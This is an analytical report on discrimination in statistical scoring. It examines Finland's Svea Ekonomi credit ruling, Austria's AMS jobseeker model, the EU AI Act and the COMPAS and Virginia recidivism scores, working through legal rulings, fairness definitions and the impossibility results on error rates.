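
### A refusal in rural Finland

In July 2015 a Finnish-speaking man in his thirties living in a sparsely populated area tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, refused. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the company first told him it did not have to give reasons, then said it had relied on a statistical credit score.

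He had no record of missed payments with Svea or in the national credit file, and Svea had not asked about his income. His score therefore depended on his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. For each trait, the system gave points according to how common bad credit records were among people who shared it. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. If he had been a woman, or had spoken Swedish as his first language, he would have got the credit.

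Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. On 21 March 2018, the date given in the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, the tribunal prohibited Svea from continuing the practice, under threat of a €100,000 fine.

Svea argued that unequal treatment is lawful if it is based on legislation, has an acceptable aim and uses proportionate means. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024) recount in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* that the tribunal accepted the aim, since lenders operate for profit and the law provides for credit checks. But the tribunal held that a credit check means looking at the applicant's own income, assets and payment history, and that a lender may not base its decision solely on how other people with the same traits have behaved.

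This is why a correct group statistic was no defence. Suppose 6% of men and 4% of women have bad credit records. A score that takes points off every man reflects the difference in averages, but it also takes points off the 94% of men with clean records, including this applicant.

The tribunal's distinction is less clear than it sounds, because lenders also need other borrowers' records to predict repayment from income. Still, income is a fact about what a particular applicant can afford, and Svea could have asked for it.

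The tribunal ruled out scoring by sex altogether. It found that scoring by language would in effect separate people along ethnic lines, and speakers of languages other than Finnish and Swedish scored even lower. It also found that Svea had not shown that a person's neighbourhood indicated anything about their ability to repay, and that age might be acceptable, but mainly for assessing young people.

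Svea's country manager objected that no outside body should define a lender's criteria. The company said it would appeal but did not. In October 2020 Finland's financial regulator recommended that all banks take the tribunal's reading of the law into account (FIN-FSA, 2020). Banks may use statistical methods to supplement verified information about a customer's finances, but they remain responsible for discrimination even when they buy the score from someone else.

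### Direct and indirect discrimination

Under European law, Svea's conduct was direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. The two concepts roughly match disparate treatment and disparate impact in US law.

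Sargeant and Magnusson explain the British law on direct discrimination, which developed alongside EU law and has broadly the same principles. Direct discrimination requires no hostile motive, and it includes using a feature that corresponds exactly to a protected trait. For example, when men and women had different state pension ages, a rule based on pension age discriminated directly by sex. A lender therefore can't avoid liability just by removing sex from its data.

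Showing that direct discrimination was useful, or that the groups differ, does not generally justify it. Until 2012, insurers in the EU could charge men and women different prices if actuarial data supported it. The European Court of Justice ended this in a 2011 ruling, and insurers now have to look for information more closely related to the actual risk.

Legislators have written exceptions into the law, especially for age. British financial firms, for instance, may use age to price risk. Finland's Non-Discrimination Act also allows some unequal treatment that meets the conditions Svea cited. The tribunal therefore had to examine Svea's justification even though, according to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the tribunal classed the practice as direct discrimination on several grounds at once.

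Indirect discrimination is easier to justify. The organisation must show that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. This depends on whether the rule serves the aim, whether a less discriminatory rule would also achieve it, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the group. Suppose Svea replaced its score with a minimum income, and 70% of men but only 55% of women met it. The company would need to show that borrowers below that income often fail to repay and that it had no other reasonable way to identify those who would repay. It would have a fair chance of success, because the tribunal listed income among the things Svea should have considered.

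The ban on using sex can also hurt women, who default less often than men and so get extra points from a score that includes sex. Finextra's *Gendered credit scoring increases women's chance of credit acceptance* reports research from the University of Edinburgh in which leaving sex out of the model put women at a disadvantage, although the model predicted equally well without it. A woman with the Finnish applicant's other traits would have got credit under Svea's old score, but might not get it under a version that ignored sex. The legal rule does not settle the moral question of whether it is fairer to judge her by women's average record.

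### The Austrian formula

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing a model in 2016 to help its advisers judge jobseekers' prospects. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) documented how it worked. The model used logistic regression, as did the cruder mortgage model described earlier. For the short term, it estimated the chance that a jobseeker would have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months.

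The published equation starts with a constant of 0.10. This represents an Austrian man under 30 who left school at the minimum age, worked in services, has no health impairment and lives in an area with a strong job market. He has been in work for most of the past four years, with no earlier spell of unemployment. The equation adds these weights for anyone who differs from him:

| Trait | Weight |
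|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (women only) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school | +0.28 |
| Higher school certificate or degree | +0.01 |
| Worked in production | +0.17 |
| Four types of weaker local job market | −0.34, −0.18, −0.83, −0.82 |
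| In work less than 75% of the time | −0.74 |
| Unemployment spells in one, two, or three to four of the past four years | +0.65, +1.19, +1.98 |
| A spell of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Earlier support, training or subsidised work | −0.57, −0.21, −0.43 |

A total of *s* corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s), which is 52% for the man at the starting point. Being 50 or over halves a person's odds of finding work, and being a woman with care duties cuts them by a quarter. Repeated spells of unemployment raise the odds, probably because people such as seasonal workers lose jobs regularly and find new ones quickly.

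A hypothetical man and woman are both 40, Austrian and trained through an apprenticeship. Both worked steadily in services in a strong local market, apart from one short spell of unemployment in the past four years. The man's total is 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90, which gives him a 71% chance. The woman, who looks after children, has a total 0.29 lower, at 0.61, which gives her a 65% chance. The man's chance would still be 71% if he also looked after children, but it would be 58% if he were 55.

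These few points matter because the service planned to sort jobseekers into three groups. The high group was for those with a short-term chance above 66%, the low group for those with less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in two years, and the middle group for everyone else. The man in the example would be in the high group and the woman almost certainly in the middle one.

According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the service planned to give the middle group the most help, such as expensive training for skilled work. It did not plan to concentrate its spending on the high group, who could expect to find work without much help, or on the low group. A negative weight would therefore move the woman in the example towards more help, but someone just above the 25% line towards less.

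### Whether a description can discriminate

The service's spokeswoman, Beate Sprenger, told the German weekly Jungle World that the algorithm reflected the real situation in the labour market. A leaflet on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry presented the model as a way to make discrimination by employers visible, and noted that the service gave women a disproportionate share of its support to counteract this discrimination.

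Critics replied that the "real situation" included structural disadvantages for women, especially those with care duties, and for people from outside the EU. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *AMS algorithm*, a study of the system, found that it had far-reaching consequences for jobseekers and called for safeguards against discrimination and for rights of access and objection. Labour minister Kocher (2021), in *Einsatz des AMS-Algorithmus*, told parliament that the system did not assign "points" to personal data. But the equation adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each trait, so the disagreement is mostly about wording.

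Holl and colleagues' own figures support the service up to a point. These are for people with complete employment records at the start of a spell of unemployment; the middle group is what remains after subtracting the other two:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| High group | 39% | 21% |
| Middle group | 58% | 74% |
| Low group | 3% | 5% |
| Correct predictions in the high group | 80% | 80% |
| Correct predictions in the low group | 85% | 84% |

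The predictions were about equally accurate for both sexes, and more women than men were in the group due to get the most help. But the table leaves out people with gaps in their records, including many who return to work after a long break. In Vienna, the model put 29% of people with such fragmented records in the low group from the start and none in the high group. The low group also grew, from 4% of people with complete records at the start to 45% of those still unemployed after a year. Holl and colleagues do not break down those later figures by sex.

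The claim that the model merely described the labour market also doesn't justify using it to allocate help. The model predicted who would find work, but an adviser deciding whom to train needs to know how much the training would help. Suppose a course raises one person's chance of a job from 20% to 40% and another's from 60% to 65%. The first person gains four times as much, but the model would show only that they have worse prospects.

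### Five years in court

Advisers across Austria were due to start using the system on 1 January 2021. In August 2020, the data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless the service had a suitable legal basis. *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), a judgment of the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, summarises the authority's reasons. The authority considered the service's general legal powers too vague to permit this kind of profiling. It also thought that the scores amounted to automated decisions, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts, because advisers with little time might adopt them routinely.

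The service replied that advisers had the final say. They were to discuss the score with the jobseeker, record any disagreement, and consider things the model ignored, such as motivation, debts and housing. Training slides from April 2020, published by the digital-rights group epicenter.works (2020), described the score as a "second opinion". In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court accepted the service's argument and lifted the ban.

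The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned that ruling on 21 December 2023, two weeks after the European Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. The Austrian court drew a test from that case and restated it in a later ruling (Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026)). Under this test, a score is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides what someone else does and so significantly affects the person scored.

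The case went back to the Federal Administrative Court, which ruled for the employment service again on 1 September 2025. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the court relied on advisers' full power to override the score. The data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary appeal.

Advisers had the authority to override a score, but that does not tell us how often they would have done so. In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, people were free to ignore the recommendations but mostly followed them. Nobody can now check whether Austrian advisers would have done the same, because the service had to delete its data and models in 2020, losing work worth about €2.5 million. Its head, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project. The litigation concerned data protection, so it did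 not settle whether the weights for sex, age and care duties were discriminatory.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It classes systems for selecting job candidates and assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to manage its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. It must also look for biases in the data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. Employers and lenders have to assign competent people to oversee the system and tell applicants that they are using it. Before first using a credit-scoring system, a lender must also assess its effects on fundamental rights, a duty that most private employers do not have. The act sets no maximum gap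 between groups, and equality law still determines which gaps are unlawful. Unlike New York City's law, the act does not require employers to publish selection rates.

Checking for bias may require data on ethnicity, religion or health, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The EU's AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose when strictly necessary. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act, extends that permission to the organisations that use the systems. A European lender might therefore no longer have to guess applicants' ethnicity from their names.

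The National Law Review reported that the same amendment postponed the duties for hiring and credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The EU said it postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies needed for enforcement.

Even then, systems already on the market will have a grace period from these duties, which the amendment also clarifies, according to *Digital omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The act covers these systems only once their design changes significantly, so a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could remain exempt until its maker makes such a change.

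## COMPAS: equal reliability, unequal errors

Many US courts use a score called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Unlike the Finnish and Austrian formulas, which used protected traits openly, COMPAS does not use race. In 2016 journalists reported that its mistakes still fell much more heavily on Black defendants than on white ones. Its developer replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both calculations were correct, and an imperfect score can seldom avoid this conflict when two groups have different base rates of reoffending.

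### What COMPAS measures

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it. The scores come from 137 questions, answered either by defendants or by staff using criminal records. Northpointe has said that the formula includes education and whether the defendant has a job, but it keeps the calculations secret.

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of a new offence, and separate scores for violence and for failing to appear in court. Northpointe calls scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

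Most of what outsiders know about how the score performs comes from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly used the scores to decide whether to release or hold people at that stage. It then searched public records up to April 2016 for new offences, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date.

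### The score at sentencing

The best-known ruling on COMPAS concerns sentencing, a later stage than the one ProPublica studied. Wisconsin prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any involvement and said he had driven the car only after the shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison cited a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk to the community, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the score violated his right to due process, either because he could not challenge a secret formula or because the formula took sex into account.

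In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis, finding that the sentencing judge had independent reasons for the sentence and that the COMPAS score had not decided it. The court held that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The scores must also come with written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that studies have questioned whether they rate too many minority offenders as high risk.

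equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* presents the ruling as approval of its product, while ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) stresses the warnings and notes that the court cited the newsroom's own investigation. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubted that the warnings would make judges sceptical, since they don't indicate how strong the criticisms are. That seems right. A judge who learns that studies have raised questions about a score of 8 still has no idea whether to treat it as a 7 or ignore it.

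The Broward data are relevant to Loomis's complaint about sex. The county did not use the separate version of COMPAS that Northpointe offers for women. Among people rated high risk there, about 61% of men and 48% of women reoffended within two years. A formula that ignores sex can therefore overstate the risk that women pose.

### The same defendants, counted two ways

ProPublica treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide says that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies. These are its counts for 6,150 Black and white defendants over two years:

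| | Low risk | Higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, new arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, new arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were later arrested again, then compared how COMPAS had rated them. The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had flagged as higher risk, was 45% (805 of 1,795) for Black defendants, about twice the 23% (349 of 1,488) for white defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk, was 28% (532 of 1,901) for Black defendants and 48% (461 of 966) for white defendants.

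Because a judge sees the score but not the outcome, Northpointe asked how often people with a given rating went on to have a new arrest. Among the people flagged, this share, called the positive predictive value, was 1,369 / 2,174, or 63%, for Black defendants and 505 / 854, or 59%, for white defendants. The flag was therefore about equally reliable for both groups, and slightly more reliable for Black defendants. COMPAS also ranked defendants about equally well within each group, scoring the riskier of two defendants higher about 62% of the time.

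The lender at the start of this report had the same pattern. The borrowers it approved repaid at the same rate in each group, but it refused far more good payers in one group.

ProPublica also found, using regression, that Black defendants were 45% more likely to be flagged than white defendants of the same sex and age band with the same number of prior offences, a similar charge and the same outcome afterwards. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because COMPAS asks about many things the regression left out, including work and education, and the answers may have differed between the groups.

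### Why equal reliability forces unequal errors

Northpointe's and ProPublica's measures are mathematically related. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group with a new arrest, and let FPR, FNR and PPV be the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value.

In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If the PPV is 60%, for example, there are two wrong flags for every three right ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

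FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in both groups. The groups differ only in their base rates, which are those in ProPublica's data:

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 51.4% | Base rate 39.4% |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 514 | 394 |
| Correctly flagged (65% of these) | 334 | 256 |
| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct) | 223 | 171 |
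| No new arrest | 486 | 606 |
| False positive rate | 46% | 28% |

When the PPV is the same for both groups, the group with more new arrests has more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones. Those wrong flags fall on a smaller number of people without a new arrest, so the group's false positive rate is higher. Setting the false positive rate at 28% for both groups while keeping the PPV at 60% would mean missing 60% of the people with new arrests in that group, compared with 35% in the other.

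Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2016. According to Han, Greenewald and Shah's *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), it shows that a non-trivial, imperfect classifier cannot have both equal predictive values and equal error rates across groups when base rates differ. The formula implies that if PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates are equal, no flag is ever wrong, or the score never correctly flags anyone.

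Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores that give a probability, with no cutoff. They considered three conditions:

- The score is calibrated, so among people with a score of 30%, for example, 30% have the outcome in each group.
- People who have the outcome get the same average score in each group.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in each group.

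All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who have the outcome, and y the average score of the rest. The group's overall average score is then px + (1 − p)y, and calibration requires this to equal p. If x and y are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, the equation must hold for two different values of p. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the score predicts every outcome correctly.

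These results apply to any method of prediction, including a judge's intuition. But they don't justify a gap of every size. If the score in the table had a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20%, the false positive rates would be 21% and 13%, and the gap would shrink from 18 points to 8. The results also don't explain why Broward had a gap in both kinds of error, since the false negative rates in the table are equal. Both gaps appear when a court applies the same cutoff to two groups and one group has a larger share of high scores. COMPAS flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants, so it flagged Black defendants more often both among people with new arrests and among people without them.

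### The objection to comparing error rates

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel argued in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that differences in error rates are poor evidence of discrimination. A group's error rate depends on the mix of people in it as well as on how each person is scored.

Suppose 500 defendants each have a 20% chance of being arrested again, another 500 each have a 60% chance, and a court flags everyone above 50%. Of the 600 people who will not be arrested again, the court flags 200, so the false positive rate is 33%. Then the police start arresting people for trivial offences and bring in another 500 defendants, each with a 20% chance, and the court flags none of them. Now 1,000 people will not be arrested again, and 200 of them are flagged. The false positive rate has fallen to 20%, even though no one's score has changed and the police have arguably become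 more unfair.

This is a good reason not to treat the gap in Broward as proof that COMPAS held Black defendants to a stricter standard, but the gap still matters. Among defendants who went on to have no new arrest, nearly half of those who were Black had a rating that could count against their release, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who were white. That is a disadvantage in the sense of disparate impact, even if everyone faced the same cutoff. Arithmetic can't settle whether either measure defines fairness, because that is a moral question.

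### A mistake in the data

Both sides used a faulty dataset. ProPublica meant to follow each person for two years, but its records ended in April 2016, so it should have dropped everyone assessed after 1 April 2014. It dropped only those without a new arrest. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found 998 people who should have been dropped, all with a new arrest. Removing them lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%.

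| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates do not change, because they leave out anyone with a new arrest. The false negative rates barely change, because COMPAS had rated the 998 much like the other people with new arrests. ProPublica's main finding therefore holds. The difference in base rates that drives the impossibility results also remains. The correction has a larger effect on the score's apparent usefulness. About half of the people it flagged had no new arrest, which makes the flag look less reliable for both groups. Northpointe missed the error in its reply.

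Equal reliability is also only approximate. Han and colleagues followed 8,690 of the Broward defendants from their first release and compared Black and white people within the same risk band. They found no significant difference in the medium and high bands. In the low band, Black defendants had new arrests sooner and more often, by up to 6.5 percentage points, even among people with identical scores. The difference became detectable after about nine months of follow-up. A low score was therefore somewhat too favourable to Black defendants as a prediction of arrest. Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, work and support after release may explain the difference, though they also mention differences in policing.

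### Arrests are not crimes

Every figure so far is based on arrests, so someone who commits a crime and escapes arrest counts as a success, and someone arrested by mistake counts as a failure. If the police watch one group more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high.

If Black and white defendants in Broward reoffended equally often, and the police arrested only people who had reoffended, the police would have to catch Black reoffenders about 1.4 times as often as white ones to produce the corrected rates of 43% and 30%. For drug offences, a gap of that size is easy to believe. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites national data in which Black people make up 12.5% of users of illegal drugs and 29% of drug arrests. That works out to nearly three times as many arrests per Black user as per user in the rest of the population.

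The evidence for other crimes is less clear. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that found no higher rate of violent crime among Black people after accounting for factors such as poverty and neighbourhood. But a group that reoffends more often because more of its members are poor still has a higher base rate, so such research may show that race is not the cause, but it does not show that the rates are equal. Policing probably accounts for part of the gap in Broward, but nobody knows how much, because there is no record of who committed crimes without being caught.

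One possible remedy is to predict only violent crime, which leaves out drug arrests, but violent crime is rare, and rare outcomes are hard to predict reliably. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates that a high COMPAS score for violence flagged 39.6% of the people in Broward who had a new arrest for violence and 9.2% of those who did not. Among 1,000 defendants of whom 3% will have such an arrest, a typical rate for violent felonies before trial, a high score would flag 12 of the 30 who will and 89 of the 970 who won't, so only 12% of the flags would be right. For half the flags to be right, the score would have to flag people who will have such an arrest at 32 times the rate of those who won't. With COMPAS, the rate is about four times as high.

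Heavy policing can distort the features as well as the labels. Many scores count past arrests and similar factors, and people in closely watched neighbourhoods collect more of these even if they are no more dangerous. Pollanen invents an example with ten such risk factors and two groups that have the same 3% rate of violence. Among people who will not be violent, each factor appears in 15% of the first group and 35% of the second. With the same cutoff for both groups, 64% of the people flagged in the first group will be violent, compared with 11% in the second.

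The Broward data do not show this pattern, since the flags there were right slightly more often for Black defendants. That is not much reassurance, because if heavy policing adds to people's past arrests, it probably adds to their later ones too, and each later arrest makes a flag look correct.

### Comparison with untrained people

A court that stops using COMPAS still has to make predictions, so it matters whether people predict any better. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid gave people recruited online short descriptions of the age, sex and criminal history of Broward defendants. These participants, with no expertise in criminal justice, were about as accurate as COMPAS (roughly 65%). Like COMPAS, they had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants, even when the descriptions left out race. A formula using only age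 and number of past convictions also did as well as COMPAS.

In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020), Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each guess whether they were right. Without that feedback, the algorithms' advantage was especially large. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more information about each defendant.

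The later conditions are closer to a courtroom, where a judge has a detailed file and may never learn what happened to a defendant. Together the two studies provide reasonable support for statistical prediction but little reason to use COMPAS, because a court could get the same accuracy from a two-feature formula that anyone can read. Neither study tested what judges do when they see a score and can overrule it.

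### Whether fairness costs safety

Courts could equalize error rates by using a higher risk cutoff for detaining Black defendants than white ones. Corbett-Davies and four colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (2017) that this would make the public less safe. Suppose a court can detain a fixed number of people. If it detains 100 white defendants with a 45% risk of a new arrest instead of 100 Black defendants with a 55% risk, it should expect ten more arrests among the people it releases.

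The conclusion follows if arrests measure crime equally well in both groups. If the extra ten points came entirely from closer policing of the same conduct, the exchange would lead to more arrests but no more crime.

This possibility is the best part of Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's case that fairness need not reduce accuracy. A constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests might make it better at predicting crimes. They support the argument with two analyses of the Broward data, and both have problems.

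The first analysis estimates the effect of race on the score by comparing Black people with others who had similar recorded characteristics. The Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher, and the article concludes that race caused the difference. That conclusion follows only if the groups did not differ in anything else that affects the score. According to the article, the comparison accounts for criminal history, but the listed variables include no measure of past offences. COMPAS scores rise with the number of prior offences, and Black defendants in Broward had longer records on average, so this omission could account for much of the estimated effect.

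The list includes a recommended level of supervision, which probably depends on the score. Holding that level constant would hide part of any real gap, so the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The estimate is also less precise than it appears, because the 60,789 observations are divided equally among COMPAS's three scores, which suggests that most people appear at least three times.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai could reply that longer records are an effect of race if police arrest Black people more readily, and it would be reasonable to include them. But the estimate would then combine the effects of policing with those of the score, and would not show that COMPAS treats people with the same record differently by race.

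They also fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS scores. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high rating in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They infer that COMPAS probably amplified the bias in its data by at least as much. But this model learned from COMPAS's ratings, not from the records that Northpointe used to build COMPAS. A cutoff alone can also cause such an increase. If 60% of one type of defendant and 40% of another have high ratings, a model that gives everyone the most common rating for their type will rate all of the first type high and none of the second.

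Their second analysis tests what fairness constraints do to predictions. One constraint required the model to rate equal shares of Black people and others as low risk, and another required equal error rates. They checked each constrained model, and a standard one for comparison, against the later arrests of 1,244 people, using Barenstein's correction. (The article defines "positive" in two ways. These totals take it to mean low risk, which is the only reading that fits the arrest rates.)

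| Model | Rated high, no new arrest | Rated low, new arrest | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, for comparison with equal shares | 90 | 231 | 74% |
| Equal shares rated low | 3 | 421 | 66% |
| Standard, for comparison with equal error rates | 141 | 151 | 77% |
| Equal error rates | 39 | 261 | 76% |

The model with equal shares equalized them by rating almost everyone low risk, including 607 of the 621 Black people and 614 of the 623 others. It gave a low rating to 421 of the 441 people who had a new arrest. A court could achieve much the same result by ignoring the score. This leaves the public no worse off only if hardly any of the extra 190 people the model missed had done anything harmful.

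The model with equal error rates is better evidence for Cofone and Khern-am-nuai. It made only eight more mistakes than the standard model, but it wrongly flagged 102 fewer people and gave low ratings to 110 more people who had new arrests. Which model someone prefers would therefore depend on whether they think a needless detention is worse than a missed arrest. Its error rates were still unequal when measured by later arrests. Among people with no new arrest, it wrongly flagged 8% of Black people and 3% of others.

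Even if arrests are biased, a constraint helps only if it corrects by roughly the right amount. Equal shares would be right if the groups reoffended equally often, and would overcorrect if they did not. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could correct too much or too little. They offer a hint about the size of the bias: their 12% to 19% is similar to an 11-point racial gap in pretrial detention from another study. But neither figure measures the difference between arrests and crimes, so the similarity is little evidence of how large the bias is.

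A more limited remedy, which needs no estimate of the overall bias, is to leave out features that reflect policing rather than behaviour. Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, whose 2024 work the article cites, consider someone who lives in a heavily policed area. The address correctly predicts more arrests but wrongly suggests more crime, so a model can estimate crime better without it. The lender in the opening example had the same reason to drop postcode, which predicted only the errors in its files. A court could leave out such features without deciding in advance what share of each group should be rated high risk, although it would still need evidence about which features those are.

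## Virginia's sentencing score: what judges did with it

ProPublica and Northpointe argued about how well COMPAS predicts, but neither could show what judges did with its scores. Virginia offers better evidence on that because its courts began using a risk score statewide in 2002, to keep low-risk people out of prison, and the state has detailed records of felony sentences from before and after.

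### The points and the cutoff

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison to punishments such as probation. The state's new sentencing commission had to find a way to choose which offenders to divert.

The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to learn which traits were associated with a new felony conviction within three years. It used the results to make a checklist that assigns points for the type of offence, additional offences, age, sex, employment, marital status, recent arrests, past felony convictions and past time in jail or prison. The checklist does not include race. The score applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and for whom the state's sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison.

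*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) is the main evaluation of the score. In an earlier draft, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) report that being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more earlier spells in jail or prison added only nine. Suppose two men are convicted of larceny. The younger has no job, and the older has a job but also earlier felony convictions. The points for age and earlier spells are Virginia's, and the other numbers are invented.

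| | Man aged 24 | Man aged 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 13 | 0 |
| Five or more earlier spells in jail or prison | 0 | 9 |
| All other items | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 37 | 33 |
| Below a cutoff of 35? | No | Yes |

The man who has been locked up five times is recommended for diversion, but the man who has never been locked up is not. Virginia raised its cutoff by three points in 2004, and the same increase here would result in both men being recommended.

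A probation officer or prosecutor fills in the checklist. If the total is below the cutoff, they tick the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the judge's cover sheet. The sheet does not give the defendant's chance of reoffending. Judges can ignore the recommendation without explaining why, because both the ordinary sentence and the alternative comply with the guidelines.

Among defendants for whom the guidelines recommended the same prison sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to get a low-risk rating. The items that contributed most to this gap were earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. A 2013 revision dropped the social and economic items, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this changed racial disparities in sentencing.

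### Effects on sentences and reoffending

Defendants just below the cutoff are much like those just above it, except that only those below get the recommendation. In the draft, defendants just above the cutoff were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. Their sentences were about 1.75 months longer, compared with an average of just under 11 months, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published article. So the recommendation influenced judges, and prosecutors too, since most cases end in guilty pleas and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate.

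Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing changes in eligible cases with changes in other felony cases over the same four years, nearly 65,000 cases in all. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all felony sentences equally. They found no fall in the share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison, which had been 79%. Their estimate was a rise of one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

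After 2002, the relationship between a defendant's predicted risk and the length of the sentence became about 30% stronger. Some low-risk people got shorter sentences and some high-risk people got longer ones. The total stayed roughly the same, seemingly because judges reacted to a blank box as well as to a ticked one.

Reoffending did not detectably fall, although locking up riskier people should have reduced it. Before 2002, a little under a fifth of eligible defendants had a new felony conviction within three years of sentencing. The estimated change was a rise of 0.8 percentage points, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 0.3 points. In the draft, which used an extra year of data, the rise was one point and statistically significant. The published abstract reports only that there was no detectable gain in public safety, which is the safer conclusion. However, one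 measure in the appendix, new convictions within three years of release, rose by a statistically significant 1.6 points.

The score changed sentencing too little to make a large drop in reconvictions likely. Suppose courts sentence 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk people, and the score leads them to jail six fewer of the low-risk people and six more of the high-risk ones. In the draft, among defendants who stayed out of jail, the riskiest tenth were 14 percentage points more likely to be convicted again than the safest tenth. Even with a gap that wide and sentences that prevented all new offences for three years, the swap would prevent less than one new conviction among the 200 people (6 × 0.14 = 0.84).

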